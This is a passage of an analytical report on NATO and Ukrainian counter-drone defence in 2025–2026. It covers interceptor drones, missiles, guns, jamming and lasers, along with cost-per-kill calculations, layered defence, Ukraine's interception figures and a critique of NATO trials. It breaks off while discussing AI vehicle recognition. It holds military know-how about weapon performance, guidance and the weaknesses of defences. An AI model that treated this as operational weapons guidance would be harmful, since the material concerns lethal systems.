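An interceptor drone either rams its target or sets off a small warhead beside it. Mobility Engineering's *Airbus Tests Low Cost Missile on New Bird of Prey Interceptor Drone* cites the American think tank CSIS for the Ukrainian price. Ukraine's models range from one fired from a shotgun to systems that can engage a drone 50 km away, according to Butterworth-Hayes. On the eastern flank, Poland and Romania have Merops, while Latvia and Estonia have Blaze, a four-rotor interceptor from the Riga company Origin Robotics that one person can carry. Latvia, Estonia and Belgium received their first batches of Blaze in January 2026, according to Defence Blog's *NATO nations form drone-killing user club*.

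Guns can stop drones with bullets or with fragments from shells that burst just in front of them. The ammunition is cheap, but whatever misses falls to the ground, which limits the use of guns near towns. Automatic turrets may reduce the need for skilled gunners. Prototypes of one Ukrainian turret, Sky Sentinel, were already shooting down Shaheds, according to Euromaidan Press' *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine’s interception rate climbs to 90%*.

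Missile makers are trying to undercut traditional air-defence missiles by building smaller, simpler ones in large numbers. The Estonian company Frankenburg wants its missiles to be ten times cheaper and a hundred times faster to produce, according to Ruitenberg's *Babcock, Frankenburg plan launcher for 'smallest' anti-drone missile* (2026). Its Mark I weighs under 2 kg and reaches only about 1.5 km, according to Vozpópuli. Airbus has therefore mounted it on Bird of Prey, a reusable jet drone that can carry it to the target. If the drone returns safely, the defenders have to replace only the missile. Defense News' *Missile-wielding Airbus interceptor engages one-way attack drone in test* (2026) describes a German test in which Bird of Prey found and classified an attack drone by itself and engaged it with the missile.

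Two days before FUSE opened, the German company Helsing unveiled two faster missiles, Inferno and Ambush. It offers them at under $100,000 a shot, according to Sprenger's *Helsing unveils interceptor missiles designed to chase Russia’s fast-flying Geran drones* (2026). The American company X-Bow quotes a similar price for its Buckler, according to Axios' *X-Bow's new drone killer costs less than $100,000* (2026). Militarnyi's *Drone Designed to Counter Cruise Missiles* (2026) calls Inferno an interceptor drone because it can circle while it waits for a target and try again after a miss, so the line between missiles and interceptor drones is no longer clear. One container holds about 20 Infernos, which together would cost up to $2 million. Helsing was still developing the weapon when it gave these figures, and prices for military equipment often rise between announcement and delivery.

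Jamming works best against a drone that a pilot steers by radio. A Shahed on a programmed route needs only satellite navigation, and Russia has fitted some with 16-element antennas that can suppress signals from a jammer's direction. These antennas have made Ukrainian jamming less effective, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*. Major Modris Kairišs, who heads Latvia's Autonomous Systems Competence Centre, said tests at Sēlija had exposed a significant gap between what European electronic warfare companies produce and what a modern battlefield requires, UK Defence Journal reported. Jamming can also send drones off course, and stray drones were the original problem in the Baltic states.

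A laser heats one spot on a drone until something fails. This can take several seconds, during which the beam can't be used on anything else. A microwave weapon disrupts the electronics of every drone in its beam, so it is better suited to swarms. The prices in the table are the British defence ministry's 2024 estimates for its DragonFire laser and an experimental radio-frequency weapon. They cover only the shot, not the machine, which costs far more. *From laser to F-16 cannon* (Katola, 2026) reports that Ukraine used six methods, including a laser, against jet drones within 13 days in November, but a presidential adviser thought it too early to discuss serial production.

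### What AI does inside an interceptor drone

The AI in an interceptor is mainly used for steering. A ground radar detects the target and sends its position straight to the autopilot of the Blaze interceptor. A Shahed flies about 1.5 km in half a minute, so the autopilot has to aim for where the target will be when the interceptor reaches it, and it corrects the interceptor's course as new radar data arrive.

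The radar can bring the interceptor close but usually can't guide it to a hit, because a position error of 100 metres is far larger than the Shahed's wingspan of about 2.5 metres. A camera on the interceptor guides the last part of the flight. If the camera's image is 640 pixels wide and covers 30 degrees, a Shahed 1 km away is about 3 pixels across. At 200 metres it is about 15, which gives image-recognition software a much better chance of telling it from a bird.

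The software then locks on, following the same object from one frame to the next. It steers so that the target stays in the same direction while growing larger in the image, which means the two are on course to collide.

A person could also steer the interceptor by watching its video, but the video arrives with a delay. If an interceptor at 270 km/h meets a Shahed head-on at 185 km/h, they close by 126 metres a second, so they get 25 metres closer during a delay of a fifth of a second. Onboard software avoids this delay and keeps working if jamming cuts the video link. Pixel Lock, a program from the French company Alta Ares, can either help a pilot find the target or steer by itself, according to Army Recognition's *Europe Strengthens Counter-Drone Defenses With Airbus-Alta Ares AI Interceptors After Ukraine Lessons* (2026).

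Descriptions of Blaze as "fully autonomous" refer to how it flies. Ruitenberg (2026) reports in *At a NATO range in Latvia, hits and misses* that an operator decides whether to trigger the warhead. The operator can also cancel an attack and call the interceptor back, Gosselin-Malo (2025) reports in *Belgium buys drone-on-drone tech made in Latvia*. Launching against a doubtful target therefore costs less, because the crew can reuse a recalled interceptor.

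Cameras work less well in bad weather. Light rain reduced visibility during demonstrations at Sēlija in May 2026, where some interceptors hit and others missed. Inferno has a small radar for the final approach, and Helsing says it works in any weather. The cold of Baltic winters is another difficulty. Alta Ares gives −20°C as the lower limit for its jet-powered interceptor, Black Bird, but reported successful flights in Estonia in February with −25°C at altitude.

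### Cost per kill

In a May 2026 report, Ali Javaheri, an analyst at the data firm PitchBook, advised investors to look for defences that cost less than $30,000 per engagement against Shahed-type drones. Suppose that a single shot costs $30,000 and succeeds 60 per cent of the time. Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council gives a success rate of over 60 per cent for interceptor missions, so this is a reasonable assumption. If the crew keeps firing until it hits, the average cost of a kill is the price of a shot divided by its chance of success:

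$30,000 / 0.6 = $50,000

At a 60 per cent success rate, a shot would have to cost $18,000 for the crew to bring drones down at an average of $30,000 each. With a $3,000 Ukrainian interceptor and the same success rate, the average would be $5,000. One of Helsing's $100,000 missiles would need an 80 per cent success rate to get the average down to $125,000.

The calculation assumes that the crew waits to see whether the first shot has missed. If there is no time to wait, the crew may fire two shots at once. Two $30,000 shots have an 84 per cent chance of at least one hit, which works out at about $71,000 per kill. Earlier detection therefore saves money by giving the crew time to check the first shot before firing a second.

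### How many get through?

If each shot has a probability p of success and the shots are independent, the share of drones that survive n shots is (1 − p)ⁿ. With two shots at 70 per cent each, this is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so about 9 of 100 drones get through.

Shots are independent if the failure of one doesn't make the failure of the next more likely. In practice, one failure often does make another more likely, because both interceptors may follow the same wrong track, use the same faulty software or depend on the same jammed link. Fog can also affect both shots. Suppose an interceptor with a camera hits 85 per cent of the time on clear nights and 10 per cent on foggy ones, and one night in five is foggy. Its average is still 70 per cent. But after two shots, 2 of 100 drones get through on a clear night and 81 on a foggy one, for an average of 18. That is twice the 9 that would get through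 if the shots were independent.

A third shot of the same kind would reduce the average only from 18 to 15. If the second shot came instead from a radar-guided missile that hits 70 per cent of the time in any weather, the average would fall back to 9. Defenders therefore gain more from combining weapons that fail for different reasons than from buying more of the same kind.

### Why defence is layered

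Layers also save expensive weapons. Suppose that 100 drones attack, and that each layer gets one shot at every drone that reaches it. The success rates are invented and the failures are independent:

| Layer | Drones arriving | Chance of a kill | Cost of a shot | Total cost | Drones left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interceptor drones | 100 | 70% | $30,000 | $3 million | 30 |
| Guns | 30 | 50% | $10,000 | $0.3 million | 15 |
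| Traditional missiles | 15 | 80% | $1 million | $15 million | 3 |

The three layers together cost $18.3 million and let 3 drones through, whereas missiles alone would cost $100 million and let 20 through. Even in the layered defence, missiles account for more than four-fifths of the cost, so improving the first two layers would save the most money.

The interceptors' different ranges make a layered defence possible. Alta Ares says its X-Lock interceptor has a range of 15 km and Black Bird 30 km, so Black Bird could engage first and X-Lock could engage any drones that got through. Guns close to the protected site would fire last. The layers still need a shared command system, or two crews may fire at the same drone and let another through. Airbus and Alta Ares agreed in June 2026 to connect the two interceptors to Airbus's air-defence software.

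Decoys add to the cost of every layer of defence. Russia launches hundreds of them, according to RBC-Ukraine (2026), and the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, found that they made up 38 per cent of the drones sent against Ukraine in December 2025. If defenders can't tell decoys from armed drones and spend $50,000 to stop each drone, they pay about $81,000 for every armed drone they stop.

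### Sensors, crews and unused stock

A defended site costs money even when no drones attack. Suppose, with invented figures, that its sensors and command system cost $2 million a year and its crews another $2 million. It also keeps 200 interceptors at $30,000 each and replaces them every three years because they go out of date, which adds $2 million a year. The total is $6 million a year.

If a drone defence system shoots down six drones a year, each interception costs about $1 million, and halving the interceptor's price cuts that cost by less than a fifth. If it shoots down 1,200, each interception costs about $55,000, and halving the interceptor's price saves nearly half. Latvia is currently in the first situation, and Ukraine is in the second. In peacetime, Latvia would probably save more by sharing sensors with its neighbours and training crews to cover several sites than by negotiating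 a lower price per shot. Crews may also be scarce, since allies want to train five times as many drone operators by the end of 2027, according to NATO.

### Must the defence cost less than the drone?

Javaheri put the price of a Shahed-type drone at $15,000 to $50,000 and that of the interceptors used against such drones in the Middle East at $1 million to $12 million. Each interceptor therefore cost 20 to 800 times as much as the drone. Wilson Center's *The Drone Revolution* quotes the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, who said after the 2025 drone incursion into Poland that using the latest fighter jets against cheap drones was "absolutely not sustainable". Many people conclude that a defence must cost less than the drone it stops.

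For a single shot, this is wrong. The defender should compare the price of the shot with the damage it is likely to prevent. A shot is worth taking, in purely financial terms, if

C < p × q × V

where C is its cost, p is its chance of success, q is the chance that the drone would otherwise hit something valuable, and V is the damage it would do. Suppose that a drone has a 50 per cent chance of doing $10 million of damage to a power station. A shot with an 80 per cent chance of stopping it prevents $4 million of damage on average. A $100,000 missile is then a bargain, and even a $1 million missile is worth firing, although the drone may have cost only $20,000. If people are in danger, the case for firing is stronger still. If the drone is a known decoy on its way to an empty field, even a $3,000 interceptor is a waste.

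The claim is more convincing for a long war, because an attacker who spends less on each drone than the defender spends on stopping it can keep sending more. But each side's resources matter too. Ukraine's military intelligence estimated in August 2026 that Russia was making about 3,000 Geran-4 and Geran-5 jet drones a month, according to the Kyiv Independent's *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech*. At $125,000 per kill, stopping a year's output would cost $4.5 billion. NATO's European members, whose combined economy is roughly ten times Russia's, could pay this even if the drones cost less to make than to stop.

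Obtaining enough missiles in time would be harder than paying for them. Ruitenberg reported from Sēlija that Iranian drone attacks made the United States use up years of interceptor production within weeks. Frankenburg and the Polish state company PGZ plan a factory that could make up to 10,000 Mark I missiles a year. Russia could make more than three times as many jet drones in that time, and many targets would need more than one shot. Affordable missiles can still run out, so output matters at least as much as price.

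### What Ukraine has achieved

Ukraine shows that cheap interceptors can work on a large scale. According to its security council, the country produced 100,000 of them in 2025. In April 2026 the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said that output was two to three times what the forces needed, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine doubled all of 2025’s interceptor drones in just four months* (2026). Interceptors shot down over 1,500 Russian drones in February, including 70 per cent of the Shaheds over Kyiv and its outskirts, according to Gwara Media's *Interceptor drones destroyed over 1500 Russian drones launched to attack Ukraine* (2026).

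Fedorov also said that interceptors had downed more than 33,000 drones in March. That doesn't show a 20-fold improvement within a month, because his count covers drones of various types. Russia launched only about 5,000 long-range drones a month that winter, so the great majority must have been smaller ones. His statement that interceptors cost "dozens of times less" than Shaheds also looks too generous, since the prices given by CSIS and Javaheri imply that they cost about 4 to 25 times less.

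Sources also disagree about what share of drones the interceptors destroy. Colonel Yurii Cherevashenko, who commands Ukraine's uncrewed air defences, said in February that interceptors accounted for 30 per cent of the drones destroyed, according to *Interceptor drones down one in three Russian drones* (Romanenko, 2026). A researcher quoted by the Ukrainian news site dev.ua said that the figure was a share of all the drones detected. If Ukraine stops 81 per cent of drones by all means, 30 per cent of those detected equals 37 per cent of those destroyed. By either account, other defences destroyed more drones than interceptors did.

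Overall, Ukraine stopped 81 per cent of the 5,131 drones that Russia launched in December 2025, and 987 got through, or about 32 a night. According to Janes, Fedorov later reported that the share of Shahed-type drones it stopped had risen from 83 to 91 per cent. That nearly halves the number that get through, from 17 in 100 to 9. These are Ukraine's own figures, and it has reasons to present its defences favourably, though it has published bad months as well as good ones.

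### Jet drones and mass attacks

Russia responded to the interceptors with faster, jet-powered drones. Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi (2026) report in *A war of drones* that Russia launched about 350 of them in June 2026 and 1,500 in July, and that the share of all drones that Ukraine intercepted fell. They blame Ukraine's military and political leaders for failing to anticipate this.

Faster drones leave defenders less time to respond and are harder to catch. If radar detects a jet drone flying at 450 km/h when it is 45 km from a power station, the crew has six minutes before it arrives, compared with almost 15 for a Shahed. A crew that needs ten minutes to launch an interceptor would be too late, and one that needs five would have a minute left. X-Lock, with a top speed of 270 km/h, could meet the jet drone head-on but not catch it from behind, so it could not try again after a miss. Alta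 Ares says its Black Bird can reach 670 km/h, which should be fast enough to catch the drone, but the highest speed recorded in the Estonian trial was 450 km/h.

Ukraine has been catching up with Russia's jet drones, although the figures vary from one attack to the next. It was shooting down 55 per cent of them in late September, according to *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* (Zoria, 2026). A few days later the air force reported a record 84 per cent, including drones it had jammed, according to *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed drones* (NV, 2026). The rate for the Geran-4 was nearly 60 per cent in late October, according to *Ukraine intercepts nearly 60% of Russia’s Geran-4 jet drones* (Murdoch, 2026). Ukraine needed F-16 and Mirage fighters as well as interceptors and mobile gun crews to reach these rates, so part of the old cost problem had returned.

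In one week of late November, Ukraine shot down 77 per cent of Russia's jet drones and stopped 91 per cent of the others, according to *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026). About 255 jet drones and 70 others got through, which implies that Russia launched roughly 1,100 jet drones and 800 others that week. In August, most of the drones were still propeller-driven, according to *Jet-powered UAVs make up two-thirds of some Russian strike packages* (Rozouvan, 2026). President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said Russian documents showed plans to spend $12 billion on jet drones and loitering munitions in 2027. An eastern-flank country that buys only interceptors designed for the Shahed-136 may therefore be preparing for a threat that is becoming less important.

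Large attacks make the shortage of time worse. A Shahed takes almost ten minutes to cross a defended zone 30 km deep, and a jet drone at 450 km/h takes four. If a crew needs four minutes for each engagement, it can attempt two against Shaheds but only one against jets. To take one shot at each of 50 drones arriving together, the defenders would need 25 crews if the drones were Shaheds and 50 if they were jets. Software that lets one operator supervise several interceptors could reduce the number of crews needed. Helsing says that Contra, the air-defence system that includes Inferno, is designed to track and intercept hundreds or even thousands of targets at once, but the defenders would also need at least as many interceptors within reach.

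### Nine million drones a year

The headline of Cazalet's report from FUSE includes the phrase "destroying 9 million drones a year". This figure is best understood as an indication of how large a future war might be. It can't be the number of drones destroyed in Latvia, and it is far too high for long-range attack drones, which Russia was launching at a rate of about 62,000 a year in December 2025.

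The figure becomes plausible if it includes the small drones that both armies use near the front. C-UAS Hub's *EU defence minister warns Europe will need millions of drones* reports that the EU's defence commissioner, Andrius Kubilius, thought Russia could have around five million drones. It also puts Ukraine's expected output for the year at more than four million. Even at the rate of their record month, when they made 33,000 kills, Ukraine's interceptors would destroy only about 400,000 drones a year.

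At a 60 per cent success rate, destroying 9 million drones would take 15 million interceptors, or 150 times Ukraine's production in 2025. The interceptors would cost $45 billion at $3,000 each and $450 billion at $30,000. Many of the targets would be commercial drones worth a few hundred dollars, much less than even a Ukrainian interceptor. An army facing that many drones would have to rely mainly on guns, jamming and attacks on the operators, and keep its interceptors for the larger drones that fly past the front.

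## What have the trials shown so far?

The trials have shown that equipment from different countries and makers can exchange data in the field, and that small interceptors can hit target drones on a range. NATO has published hardly any figures on how often either works. The trials became more demanding between October 2025 and October 2026. Participants mostly connected products to a network at first, and later tried to run several groups of sensors and weapons as a single defence.

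### DiBaX 2025

More than 300 technical participants worked on the 2025 edition of DiBaX, at Ādaži and online, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation. They had to combine networks, drones, sensors and AI from many companies into one system and test it in different scenarios. LMT, the integrator, reported that data from several countries' systems reached a common operating picture over 5G and satellite links. LMT was describing its own work, but the claim is modest and plausible.

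ACT published little about how well the parts performed. Teams tried using AI to identify targets, but ACT gave no accuracy figure. The drone flights between Estonia and Latvia stress-tested the handover of control, and the team recorded technical, regulatory and procedural lessons. ACT did not say how long a handover took or whether one ever failed.

The organisers were proudest that soldiers brought down a drone with their first shot. Brigadier General Aivars Krjukovs of the Latvian armed forces told Gifford that a soldier normally has to identify the target, aim, control his breathing and fire, whereas this equipment identified the drone and destroyed it at once. One such hit is weak evidence of accuracy, because a weapon that hits one time in five will also hit with its first shot one time in five, and nobody said how many other shots the participants took that fortnight. Krjukovs also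 said that soldiers wanted some of the equipment immediately, which may be better evidence, since soldiers have little patience for things that are awkward to use.

Warren Low, who directed the experiment, was more open about failure than most officials. He told Gifford that problems had come up many times, but did not describe them. He said the companies had solved them together and called this his proudest moment.

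### The Sēlija innovation range

In March 2026 NATO began separate tests at Sēlija. Of the five pilot ranges in the alliance's Rapid Adoption Action Plan, only the Latvian one specialises in drones and defences against them. The others cover cyber defence in Estonia, communications in Finland and Sweden, underwater systems in Italy and shallow waters in the Netherlands, according to NATO (2026).

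Companies from NATO countries and Ukraine attended the first campaign, along with military users and government officials. NATO describes the work as testing, evaluation, verification and validation. In engineering, verification usually means checking that a product meets its specification, and validation means checking that it meets its users' needs. An interceptor that reaches its specified speed would pass verification, but it could still fail validation if a crew wearing gloves needs ten minutes to launch it.

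*UAS and C-UAS tested at NATO Innovation Range in Latvia* (Rozouvan, 2026) names one of the products, the Raven X4 interceptor from RDC Systems. NATO's account covers the campaign's purpose and the site's advantages, but not the results. NATO lists the campaign of 7 December 2026 as the fifth in the counter-drone series.

### One cell in Romania, April 2026

NATO's Allied Command Transformation (ACT) and the Romanian defence ministry ran Crucible 1-26, the first LCI-X event, at the Capu Midia range on the Black Sea. About 500 people brought some 215 systems, including radars, microphones, radio receivers, jammers and weapons, according to ACT's *From Experimentation to Capability* (2026). They combined these into a single counter-drone cell and tested it against target drones, some of which flew over the sea to imitate a swarm.

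ACT assessed the cell as a whole, not product by product. This is a sensible way to test integration, because a good radar is useless if nobody receives its data. But a hit reveals little about any one product, and a miss does not show which part caused it.

The test area was only about 2.5 km across, a distance that a Shahed-type drone covers in 50 seconds. About half the people there came from industry. Company engineers can restart a frozen program or correct a setting within minutes, but they will not be at a border post at night. ACT mentioned small drones flying overhead and a successful interception, but did not say how many drones flew or how many survived. It nevertheless described the event as a baseline for later ones.

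### TIE26 and its four criteria, May 2026

The Technical Interoperability Exercise (TIE26) was the closest of the trials to a graded test. The Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre hosted it in the Netherlands from 11 to 22 May. About 300 people took part, and 40 companies from 11 NATO countries, Ukraine and Australia supplied more than 60 commercial systems and 40 C2 programs. The organisers tested these live in a controlled environment (NCIA, *Allies and industry test the latest counter-drone technology during NATO exercise*, 2026). Interceptors also flew against "enemy" drones, a change NCIA made because of the war in Ukraine.

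NCIA named four main criteria but did not define them, so the explanations here follow common engineering usage:

| Criterion | What it covers | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Track stability | Keeping one continuous track on one object | The track breaks off and restarts under a new number, so one drone looks like two |
| Sensor-to-C2 integration | Getting detections to the command software complete and on time | The position arrives without its margin of error |
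| Identification performance | Labelling objects correctly | A bird gets the label "drone", or a drone the label "bird" |
| Engagement chain effectiveness | Turning a detection into a successful defence | The crew receives an accurate track after the drone has passed |

These are good criteria, particularly the last one, because small failure rates compound along the chain. If tracking, data transfer, identification and interception each work 90 per cent of the time, and their failures are independent, the whole chain works 0.9⁴ = 66 per cent of the time, even though every company involved could truthfully advertise 90 per cent for its own part.

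The criteria have been made public, but the scores have not. NCIA's account of the exercise contained no results because it was published a day before the exercise ended. In August, NCIA wrote that the best-performing C2 systems had gone on to the next exercise, so the agency must have compared them. It did not name the systems or say how many of the 40 programs had qualified.

### Hits and misses at Sēlija, 26 May 2026

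The most candid public account of interceptors in action comes from Ruitenberg, a reporter who watched companies demonstrate their products to NATO staff and officials at Sēlija the day before a drone summit in Riga. The Latvian company Eraser failed in its first interception but succeeded in a later attempt. Nordic Air Defence's Kreuger 100 hit its first target, missed the second and hit the third. Origin Robotics' Blaze found and destroyed a target drone built by another Latvian firm.

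That makes four hits in six attempts, or 67 per cent, which is close to the success rate of over 60 per cent that Ukraine gives for its interceptor missions. But six attempts are far too few to rely on. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 30 to 90 per cent, even treating three different products as the same weapon. Other companies also showed their systems that day, and including their results could raise or lower the rate.

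The misses mattered in practice because Latvia was then sending mobile teams to its eastern border with interceptors from Origin Robotics and Eraser. Major Kairišs, whose centre hosts the range, told Ruitenberg that drones were "a couple of steps ahead" of the defences. He pointed out that defenders have to succeed every time, because an attacker needs only one drone to get through.

### Linking the cells, June to August 2026

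In June, ACT moved from a single cell to several at Crucible 2-26 in Oulu, Finland, where participants tried to share information and coordinate their responses between separate locations. They also had to deal with real electronic interference. Captain Joe Pisoni of the US Navy, who directs LCI-X, said the organisers used jamming and spoofing (false navigation signals) to their advantage as part of the experiment (NATO Allied Command Transformation, *NATO Advances Counter-UAS Integration Through LCI-X Crucible 2-26 in Finland*, 2026).

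ACT counted the companies' growing willingness to work together among the most encouraging outcomes. This is a real gain, because many of these firms compete for the same contracts and have reasons to keep their interfaces private. But such willingness is hard to measure, and ACT reported no figures on tracks, detections or hits.

Baltic Trust 26, which included Crucible 3-26, followed in Latvia on 3–14 August. NATO's *Baltic Trust (BATT26)* (2026) says the alliance had advanced technology for using and stopping drones but only limited live training that combined it. The exercise therefore gave soldiers the equipment that had done well in the Netherlands. NCIA's *Mission Report* (2026), a video released in September, shows them practising how to detect and stop drones in the Latvian forest. Trees make this harder by blocking radar and cameras, but the setting is suitable because forest covers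 about half of Latvia.

The cells now had to work across tactical formations and connect to NATO's own command-and-control systems. Participants tried different ways of bringing down Shahed drones, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Ukrainian, NATO troops collaborate on C-UAS battlefield tactics in Exercise Baltic Trust* (2026). The NATO Communications and Information Agency evaluated detection speed, tracking continuity and data accuracy throughout, but published none of the measurements.

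Sources disagree even on how many people took part. Unmanned Airspace reports about 650 people from 24 countries. *JATEC's Ukrainian experts advise NATO on countering drones*, from the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence, reports more than 1,000, including soldiers from 25 NATO countries and Ukraine. The larger figure may include visitors or support staff.

Results from TIE26 and Baltic Trust are hard to compare because NCIA sent the best systems from the first event to the second. Baltic Trust could therefore show how the strongest products perform, but not how the typical product on the market does. Some of the selected systems probably did well in May partly through luck and would do less well the second time. ACT had planned the series in advance, so the move to a harder event is not in itself evidence of success.

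### NATO FUSE, October 2026

FUSE brought the three strands together at the end of October. Senior visitors may have received the operational evidence the programme promised them, but the published accounts mostly describe what observers saw.

In the communications strand, Cazalet saw AI translate between C2 systems. An observer can confirm that the symbols appear on a shared screen, but it is much harder to tell from the audience whether each one has the right position and identity. Checking that would require comparing the display with a recording of where the drones actually were.

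Targeting was even harder for outsiders to judge, because it produces a decision. Cazalet mentions cross-domain targeting, in which an aircraft might find a target for a weapon on the ground or at sea to attack. The partly simulated format that NATO Allied Command Transformation had planned is a reasonable way to practise attacks far behind a front line without firing anything. Visitors can follow the message from the sensor to the simulated weapon, but they can't tell whether a staff without the software would have chosen the same target or taken longer to decide.

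There was more to see in the counter-drone strand, where Cazalet saw several methods of bringing drones down. The scenario, which Shephard presented as a demonstration of how NATO could defend its eastern border, included a swarm of drones. A swarm can be anything from a nuisance to an overwhelming attack, depending on how many drones arrive, how far apart they fly and whether they come from one direction.

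### When a hit is not enough

The target, a stand-in for the Shahed-136, came down in a long glide, which Cazalet photographed. A thermal camera from the Italian company Leonardo tracked it throughout.

A Shahed has wings, so it can glide after its engine stops. If it glides 6 metres forward for every metre of height it loses, a rough assumption for an aircraft of this shape, it could travel 6 km from a height of 1,000 metres, in about two minutes. If the defenders hit it at that height 4 km from a power station and it stayed on course, it could still reach the station. From 300 metres, it would come down after 1.8 km.

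A drone is also still dangerous after it loses power. A Shahed weighs about 200 kg, and at 50 metres a second it has about as much kinetic energy as a family car at 70 km/h. Its warhead may explode on the ground or lie unexploded, like the one at Kouvola in Finland. A hit that breaks off a wing brings the drone down sooner, but it may land near people instead of where the defenders wanted it to fall. Detonating the warhead in the air prevents it from exploding on the ground, but fragments still fall.

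A trial that records only hits will therefore overstate how much protection the defence gives. If defenders hit eight of ten drones and two of the eight glide on into the protected site, the hit rate is 80 per cent, but the defence has kept out only 60 per cent of the drones. A better record would include where each drone was when the interceptor hit it, where and in what condition it came down, and what was on the ground there.

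Early interception also matters because a drone can keep gliding towards its target after it is hit. In the invented power station example, defenders who responded slowly intercepted the drone about 8 km from the station, while faster defenders intercepted it 17 km away. A drone that could glide 6 km would fall short in both cases, but by only about 2 km with the slower response.

After an armed drone is brought down, teams still have to make it safe and preserve evidence of who sent it. DiBaX 2025 ended with a simulated counter-drone operation followed by a bomb-disposal mission. The European Defence Agency has rehearsed both tasks in a tabletop exercise, according to Großwald's *EDA's European Vigilant Shield Rehearses What Follows a Downed Weaponised Drone* (2026). The agency plans a wargame in 2027 and a field trial in 2028. Until then, bomb-disposal teams will have to learn much of this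 work from real incidents.

### How realistic were the tests?

The organisers largely controlled how the target drones flew. In Romania, ACT flew the drones itself. At Baltic Trust, Ukrainian experts from JATEC, the joint NATO–Ukraine centre in Poland, adjusted the flight parameters to match front-line conditions and made sure that the crews playing the enemy kept to their flight plans. Controlled flights help keep soldiers and visitors safe, and companies can only compare their results if they face the same target.

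Scripted flights are a better test of defence against stray drones, which have caused most of the trouble in the Baltic states and don't adapt, than against an enemy who changes tactics after every failure. But the targets that observers described were small drones and a stand-in for the propeller-driven Shahed, while Russia is increasingly using jet-powered drones. JetDrones, a German company, brought jet-powered interceptors to Sēlija in May, but testing them fully requires fast targets.

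Forewarning is a more serious problem than scripting. Participants know that drones will come, on which days and over which ground. At Sēlija in May, the range was a cleared square 2 km on each side. In the Utena district and at Lake Drīdzis, the defenders did not see the drone at all, and a demonstration in which everyone already knows where to look cannot show whether detection has improved.

A closed range also makes identification software look better than it is. When 10 of every 100 tracks were attack drones, 47 per cent of the hypothetical microphone classifier's alarms were correct. On a range where 90 of every 100 tracks are target drones, 99 per cent of its alarms would be correct, even with no improvement in the software. NATO could test the software in ordinary use by running it for a month beside a normal flight path and counting the false alarms.

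The conditions were fairly realistic. Gifford described the two weeks of DiBaX 2025 as mostly cold, wet and dark, and it rained lightly during the demonstrations in May. The interference in Finland was real, but the experimenters did not control it. Unless they recorded its strength, they can't know how much of a system's poor performance it caused. The events named here took place between March and early November, so they missed the coldest months. The December campaign at Sēlija could help fill that gap if the weather is bad enough.

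The organisers acknowledge failures in general terms but rarely describe them. Low spoke of many problems, and ACT's report on the same event mentions "many successes" and challenges overcome. Vladyslav Klochkov, a Ukrainian major general quoted by Unmanned Airspace, said that exercises like Baltic Trust help to identify the limitations of technologies in the field, but he did not list any. The specific misses on record come from Ruitenberg, who was present when they happened.

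Some secrecy is reasonable, because a list of what NATO's sensors miss would be valuable to Russia, and companies may be less willing to bring unfinished products if the press reports every fault. Governments have probably seen more than the public has. But the companies want sales and the organisers want support for next year's event, so both have reasons to publicise successes whatever the secrecy rules are.

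### Has anyone tested the 50 per cent cut?

No public result appears to test the promise by NATO's Allied Command Transformation (ACT) to cut the time from information to decision by more than half. ACT expected three events in 2026 to validate its approach to targeting. Participants at the first, CWIX, ran over 30,000 tests, according to *CWIX 2026. Interoperability That Delivers* (2026) by JFTC, the NATO training centre that hosts the event, but that figure doesn't measure how quickly a commander reached a decision.

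A proper test would need a comparison without the AI. Two similar staffs could work through the same scenarios, one with the software and one without, and then switch, in case one staff is better than the other. They would need new scenarios after the switch because people are faster the second time they see a problem. The experimenters would have to record whether each decision was right as well as how long it took.

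They would also need to separate the effect of AI from that of better communications. In the invented ten-minute timeline for the drone near the power station, the data link alone would have cut the total to 8 minutes 15 seconds and the AI tools alone to 6 minutes 45 seconds, so neither would have achieved a 50 per cent cut by itself.

ACT could check the speed claim with few enough runs to fit into a two-week event. Suppose that decisions now take ten minutes on average, with a standard deviation of four minutes. ACT would need about a dozen runs with the software and a dozen without to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall to five minutes, at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

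Checking whether the faster decisions are as good as the slower ones would take far more work. If the software raised the share of wrong decisions from 2 to 4 per cent, ACT would need about 1,100 decisions in each group to have the same chance of noticing. A live exercise is unlikely to produce that many, though a simulation might. ACT could therefore quite easily confirm that its software saves time but miss a doubling in wrong decisions.

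### The organisers' reply

The organisers would probably say that much of this criticism misunderstands the purpose of the events. JATEC's *Layered Counter-UAS Initiative (LCI-X) is Building NATO’s Approach to a Fast-Moving Threat* (2026) describes the aim as exposing integration problems early, through repeated cycles of testing and adapting. Pisoni made a similar point at Baltic Trust when he called technical interoperability "only the starting point".

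The trials are a poor source of kill rates because engineers looking for faults should change a product as soon as they find one. An interceptor may therefore change during a week of testing, which makes it hard to combine the results into a single rate. The trials are more useful for finding faults before an attack, such as two systems reporting different altitudes.

The reply is less convincing when NATO uses the same events to support purchases. An armament director choosing between two interceptors needs to know how often each one works, in what weather and with which crew. Finding faults and measuring reliability are both worthwhile, but they need different trials, and reliability trials should start only after the companies have stopped changing the product.

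Trials meant to find faults should still produce a record. ACT could publish how many problems each event revealed and how many the companies had fixed by the next event, without describing any of them. It could also run the same test at every event, with the same target drone on the same route. If the cell in Latvia in October lost half as many tracks as the one in Romania in April, ACT could announce the improvement and keep both numbers secret.

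## How reliable are AI targeting aids and the people who check them?

NATO has published no error rates for the targeting software it tried in Latvia, so the best evidence comes from laboratories and from other forces' exercises. That evidence covers both the software, which may misidentify objects, and the people who check its output, who may miss its mistakes.

### Recognising vehicles under nets and snow

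TNO, a Dutch research organisation that does a lot of defence work, has measured how well recognition software works on vehicles that look different from those in its training pictures. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle, none of them camouflaged. They then tested it on seven of those types with and without camouflage. They scored it by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a program names the right type and draws a tight box around the vehicle. A large fall in the score means many more mistakes, although the score is not the percentage of vehicles recognised.

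Camouflage brought the score down from 86.6 to 56.8. The team then used an AI image editor to add camouflage to the training photographs and trained the detector again:

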